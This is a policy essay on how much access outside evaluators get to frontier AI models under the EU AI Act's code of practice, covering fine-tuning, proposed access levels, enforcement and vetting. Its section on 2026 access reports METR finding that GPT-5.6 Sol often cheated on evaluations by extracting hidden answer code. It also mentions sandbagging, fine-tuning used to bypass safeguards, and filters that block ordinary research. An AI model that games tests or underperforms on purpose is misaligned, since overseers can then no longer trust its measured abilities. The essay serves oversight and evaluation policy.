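The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate and reduce those risks. A code of practice, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, describes in detail how to do so. The Act is binding but the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that does not sign the code must prove compliance in another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

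The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to having both their own staff and independent external evaluators test a model. The tests must cover at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its new model is no riskier than one it has already judged safe. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, so a company's strongest new model would rarely qualify. A signatory can also proceed without outside evaluators if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is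 acceptable.

Outside evaluators should get the same kinds of resources as the company's own test teams, including computing power and enough time to fix mistakes and repeat runs. They should also get, "as appropriate", the model's activations, gradients, token scores and intermediate reasoning, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards. The phrase "as appropriate" gives the company a great deal of discretion. The text gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, which is weaker than a fixed minimum.

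After releasing a model, signatories must give "an adequate number" of evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its reasoning, and to a version with few safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must avoid endangering public safety and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This resembles the safe harbour researchers requested in 2024, but it appears to protect only evaluators the company has accepted.

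The chapter lists fine-tuning as one way to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, and fine-tuning attacks as one kind of pressure that safeguards should withstand. Fine-tuning is not on the list of what companies must provide to outsiders. An evaluator could argue that external tests must meet the same standard as internal ones and therefore need fine-tuning too. A company could reply that fine-tuning is only an example, and that its own staff have already done it.

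When testing a model, signatories must also match the abilities of people who might misuse it. When customers could fine-tune GPT-4o, a test without fine-tuning clearly fell short of that requirement. Once a company stops selling fine-tuning, it can argue that misusers can no longer fine-tune the model unless they steal the weights. Ending the service could therefore weaken an evaluator's claim to fine-tuning access.

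### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

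The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under the Act. Enforcement has therefore begun, but these requests are an early step and do not show that the Office has tested a model or judged how a company treats outside evaluators.

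The Office has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and an Oxford computer scientist who advises it on model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

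These powers allow officials to examine a model. They give an independent researcher no right to do the same.

### What counts as appropriate access

Charnock and colleagues tried to give the code's vague wording a definite meaning. They proposed three levels of access, each combining access to the model with information about it and time to study it. Fine-tuning enters at the middle level:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Fine-tuning | Time |
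|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, including versions without refusal training; read its reasoning; turn filters off | None | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also see token probabilities and filter responses, and change how the service picks tokens | On the evaluator's own data, unfiltered | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also view and change activations, see gradients and inspect the filters directly | With the evaluator's own loss function | More than 20 business days |

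They regard AL1 as the minimum under the code and suggest that it could suit a small update or a model that poses little systemic risk. AL2 would suit a model significantly more capable than its predecessors, and AL3 a still larger advance or a case where the release decision depends on the evaluation.

Charnock and colleagues match AL2 to the code's phrase "state of the art" partly because OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning in 2023. That was a customer product with data screening, and OpenAI is now closing it. But the code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which need not mean what companies currently sell. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading companies because evaluators could work through an API under confidentiality agreements.

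The case for AL3 is less settled. They found no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence that these methods find more problems comes from open-weight models. They also acknowledge that they judged current practice from public information, and that companies may privately provide more access than they announce.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) examines outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices. Hurel and colleagues cite it as also finding no consensus on the minimum access an evaluator needs. Without a consensus, two companies can both announce an "external evaluation" even if one company's evaluator trained its model for a month and the other's only sent prompts for a few days.

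### One week for two Claude models

Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and another with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add in a note that Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with the later model. One week, or five working days, is a quarter of the code's example period.

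The short tests did not necessarily violate the code. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, before the code existed. It released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the code was published but almost a year before the AI Office had any enforcement powers. The code also gives the 20 days as an example, although Charnock and colleagues sometimes describe them as a requirement.

In a week, evaluators can run tests they have already built and notice obvious faults, but they seldom have time to design a new test or repeat one that failed. Anthropic truthfully announced that outsiders had tested the model, but finding no hidden abilities in such a short test would be weak evidence that the model had none.

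Fine-tuning would make the shortage worse. At the speeds Murphy and colleagues reported, a service running one job at a time could complete 42 to 112 jobs in a week of continuous work, and 168 to 448 in four weeks, the usual span of 20 business days. The 60-job study costed earlier might just fit into a week, but the evaluator would have little or no time left to query the models and analyse their answers.

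Longer tests require the developer to assign staff to help the evaluators and may delay a release. The developer may also change the model during those four weeks, so the evaluators would test a different version from the one the public gets. The evaluators could reduce this problem by developing their methods on an early version and repeating the most important tests on the final one.

### Rating the risks of fine-tuning

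Companies often cite security as the reason for limiting access. Hurel and colleagues examined this concern for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They held three workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluation groups and cybersecurity. They produced a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk.

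A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means that the access helps an attacker but is not the main means, and "low" means that it contributes little or indirectly. Fine-tuning belongs to a category called write access to model internals, which also covers changing activations and safety controls directly. The table compares that category with ordinary questioning of a model:

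| Risk | Questioning the model | Changing its internals, including fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | Medium |
| Learning enough to rebuild its abilities | Low | Not applicable |
| Manipulation of the model | Not applicable | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | High |
| Use for real-world harm | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium |
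| Access that continues after permission ends | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access is the riskiest kind. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. The matrix is a structured summary of expert opinion and cannot be used to calculate how often an evaluator would cause harm.

The high rating for bypassing safeguards is well supported, since Qi, Murphy and their colleagues bypassed them through commercial services. The high rating for manipulation fits a fine-tuning API less well, because Hurel and colleagues define manipulation as a lasting change that affects everyone who later uses the model. An evaluator who trains a private copy changes nothing for the public unless the developer releases that copy. Several of Hurel and colleagues' examples also involve open-weight models, including WormGPT, a criminal chatbot that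 its maker claimed to have trained from an open model. Separate ratings for private copies and for direct changes to a developer's main model would be more useful to a company deciding whether to offer fine-tuning.

The proposed controls would make a fine-tuning programme safer at modest cost. The developer would run training in an isolated environment, limit the period of access and set credentials to expire automatically. Evaluators would undergo vetting and security training, and would report dangerous abilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours. The proposals also include liability waivers or safe harbour provisions for good-faith research. The list has no entry for manipulation, although it is among the highest-rated fine-tuning risks in the matrix.

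Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data to prevent theft of the model, but this could harm research. If evaluators had to destroy the model's saved answers, nobody could regrade them or check the original analysis after the developer retired the model. A secure archive held by a third party would protect the developer's secrets and preserve the evidence.

Google supported the project and has an obvious interest in rules about access to its own models. The report includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's. Its contributors included Klyman, Harrington, Vermeulen and Trager, who had all argued for better access for outside researchers, and its conclusions favour shared rules over blanket restrictions. That makes a one-sided result less likely. Still, developers helped judge how dangerous access to their own products would be, and independent data on incidents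 would be better evidence than either side's opinion.

### Who could do what in 2026

OpenAI gave METR access to the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a "railfree" version without the usual restrictions, and a version that showed its raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and supplied a guide to setting up its coding tools. METR used the model through an API and did not report any fine-tuning.

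Even with this limited access, METR found that the model often cheated on tests of how long a software task it could complete, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Its estimate of the model's ability therefore depended heavily on how it counted those attempts. Fine-tuning might have helped with a different question, whether the model was deliberately underperforming, as fine-tuning did in Taylor and colleagues' experiment with Llama.

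Apollo's access to Anthropic's Claude Fable was narrower. According to a comment in *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 forum discussion, Apollo had no version without the strict filters on AI research and development. These filters can block the requests an evaluator would use to measure whether a model could help build its successors. A METR staff member wrote in the same discussion that permanent filters would be "pretty bad" for measuring that ability. Forum comments are weaker evidence than a published evaluation, and Apollo's access may have changed since.

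OpenAI and Anthropic also run programmes for people who are not evaluators. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Hurel and colleagues describe it as a vetting system that gives cybersecurity researchers more permissive models for defensive work, and note that it does not cover other kinds of testing. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it described as the same underlying model with different safeguards, and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

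These programmes reduce refusals for approved users, but their published descriptions include no way to train a model. For newer OpenAI models, the main known exception is Microsoft's invitation-only fine-tuning of GPT-5, which is a commercial service.

By late 2026, a member of the public with a Google Cloud account could train Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only the version on sale. METR could question a stronger model without its usual restrictions but, as far as it reported, could not train it. No publicly described programme gave an independent evaluator both kinds of access, which Charnock and colleagues' middle level requires.

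The post that opened the forum discussion listed five ways outsiders might fall behind company staff, and ranked this gap, the lack of fine-tuning, as the least serious. It mainly discussed whether safety groups could use the best models to speed up their own work, and a well-trained general model is usually enough for that. A reply pointed out that fine-tuning and access to internals matter much more for studying a model than for using it. The evidence from 2023 to 2026 supports the reply. For example, researchers could not have discovered that training GPT-4o on insecure code makes it malicious if they had only used it as an assistant.

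### When outsiders see the withheld pages

Evaluators can also learn a lot from documents. In October 2026 METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

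Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of the report. After seeing them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reader who saw only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring more.

The case supports confidential access, because METR could correct an impression that the public report would have left. It also shows the limits of that access, because the public learned which way the hidden examples moved METR's opinion but cannot inspect them to judge whether METR reacted too strongly or too weakly. METR reached its conclusion without training a model, so for some questions about a company's safety, documents are more useful than fine-tuning.

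### Governments as gatekeepers

In the United States, a developer's consent may no longer be enough to get an evaluator access to an unreleased model. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's October analysis of what it called a de facto licensing system. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate* (Harvey, 2026) linked that limited release to the question of who gets powerful models first.

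One participant in the forum discussion believed that outsiders might now need government approval to use a developer's unreleased models, access that had once been fairly easy to arrange. The claim is hard to check because in November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to *The Information*.

New laws could make access less dependent on developers' goodwill. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors will then have a legal reason to ask for evidence. But an audit of whether a company follows its own procedures might rely on records and interviews rather than experiments on a model.

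Three proposals before the US Congress would set up government evaluations, but none had become law by early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, the most directly relevant to access, is a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, reported that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Government evaluators inside a company could in principle run tests that the company would never allow through an outside API. But they would answer to the government, and an academic who doubted their findings would still need her own access.

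### The case for vetting

Developers have good reason not to sell everyone a version of their best model that will help with cyberattacks, but they can risk giving it to a few known organisations that they supervise. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning on data that the usual screening would reject.

Companies may also need secure fine-tuning for themselves. A participant in the forum discussion argued that companies will increasingly want systems on which even an untrustworthy employee could do little damage. The same protections against leaks and misuse would work for approved outsiders, who would add little to the total risk if there were only a fifth as many of them as employees. The argument about future costs is sensible, but it assumes that companies will build these systems and can supervise outsiders as well as their own staff.

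Vetting could also improve the research. A developer could explain its training procedure to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, which would help settle disputes such as the one over subliminal learning.

### Independence and secrecy

Critics can object that developers choose their own evaluators. Under the European code, companies write the criteria for selecting post-release evaluators, and an evaluator who embarrasses a company may worry about not being invited back. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams before publishing its summary.

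METR disclosed both conditions at the top of that summary. OpenAI also approved a text even though it reported record levels of cheating by its new model, but readers cannot tell whether the review removed anything. A better arrangement would let the developer object only to specified secrets, such as details of the model's design, and require the evaluator to mark each cut.

The forum participants disagreed about whether evaluators should reveal what access they have. Revealing it might attract spies who want to steal the credentials, and other groups might pester the developer for the same access. One participant thought the second risk was important, because outside access still depended on companies' goodwill and evaluators should make granting it as easy as possible. Others replied that a company can easily refuse a request, and that evaluators who don't disclose what access they lack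 put the company's interests ahead of the public's.

The critics of silence have the better argument for models already on sale. Disclosing whether METR tested a model with or without its filters reveals little to a thief, but readers need to know this to interpret the result, because an evaluator who finds no dangerous ability through a filter may only have measured the filter. The METR staff member wrote that its reports always identify the version tested. That addresses much of the concern once a report appears, but not when an evaluator lacks the access needed to write one.

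The code partly remedies this by requiring signatories to describe the access they gave outside evaluators in a report to the AI Office, and to include any available reports from those evaluators. The Office can therefore see whether a test lasted five days or 20, and whether it included fine-tuning, even if the company never tells the public.

### Who is left out

Few organisations can meet the conditions for vetted access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body, reported that few outside groups could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Developers can fairly cite that as a reason to be selective, but selectivity also keeps the number small, because new groups cannot gain experience on models they are not allowed to test. If the shortage lasts, more companies may be able to use the code's exemption for those that cannot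 find an evaluator.

An evaluator could meet the code's suggested qualifications by holding a doctorate, having equivalent experience, developing a widely used test or doing three years of relevant work. Evaluators also need suitable protection for confidential information, which is harder for a small team to meet than the qualifications. A developer could help by providing a secure remote workspace, so that a doctoral student would not have to build one.

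Safety groups that don't evaluate models also run into filters. One forum participant reported that cybersecurity filters had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling untrustworthy AI, and another reported that Claude Fable often blocked ordinary strategy research. Programmes for security professionals don't obviously cover either kind of work. These are individual complaints, but they show how a filter aimed at one danger can obstruct research on another.

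Vetting also limits which questions researchers can study. The code mentions support for academic and independent research only as an example of how a company might monitor its models after release, and its required tests concentrate on catastrophic risks. Liu and colleagues did not need an invitation to train GPT-4o and search it for memorised novels. If a company admitted only evaluators who test for risks from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, it would have no duty to admit Liu and colleagues. It would also have some reason to refuse them, since novelists could use the results against it in court.
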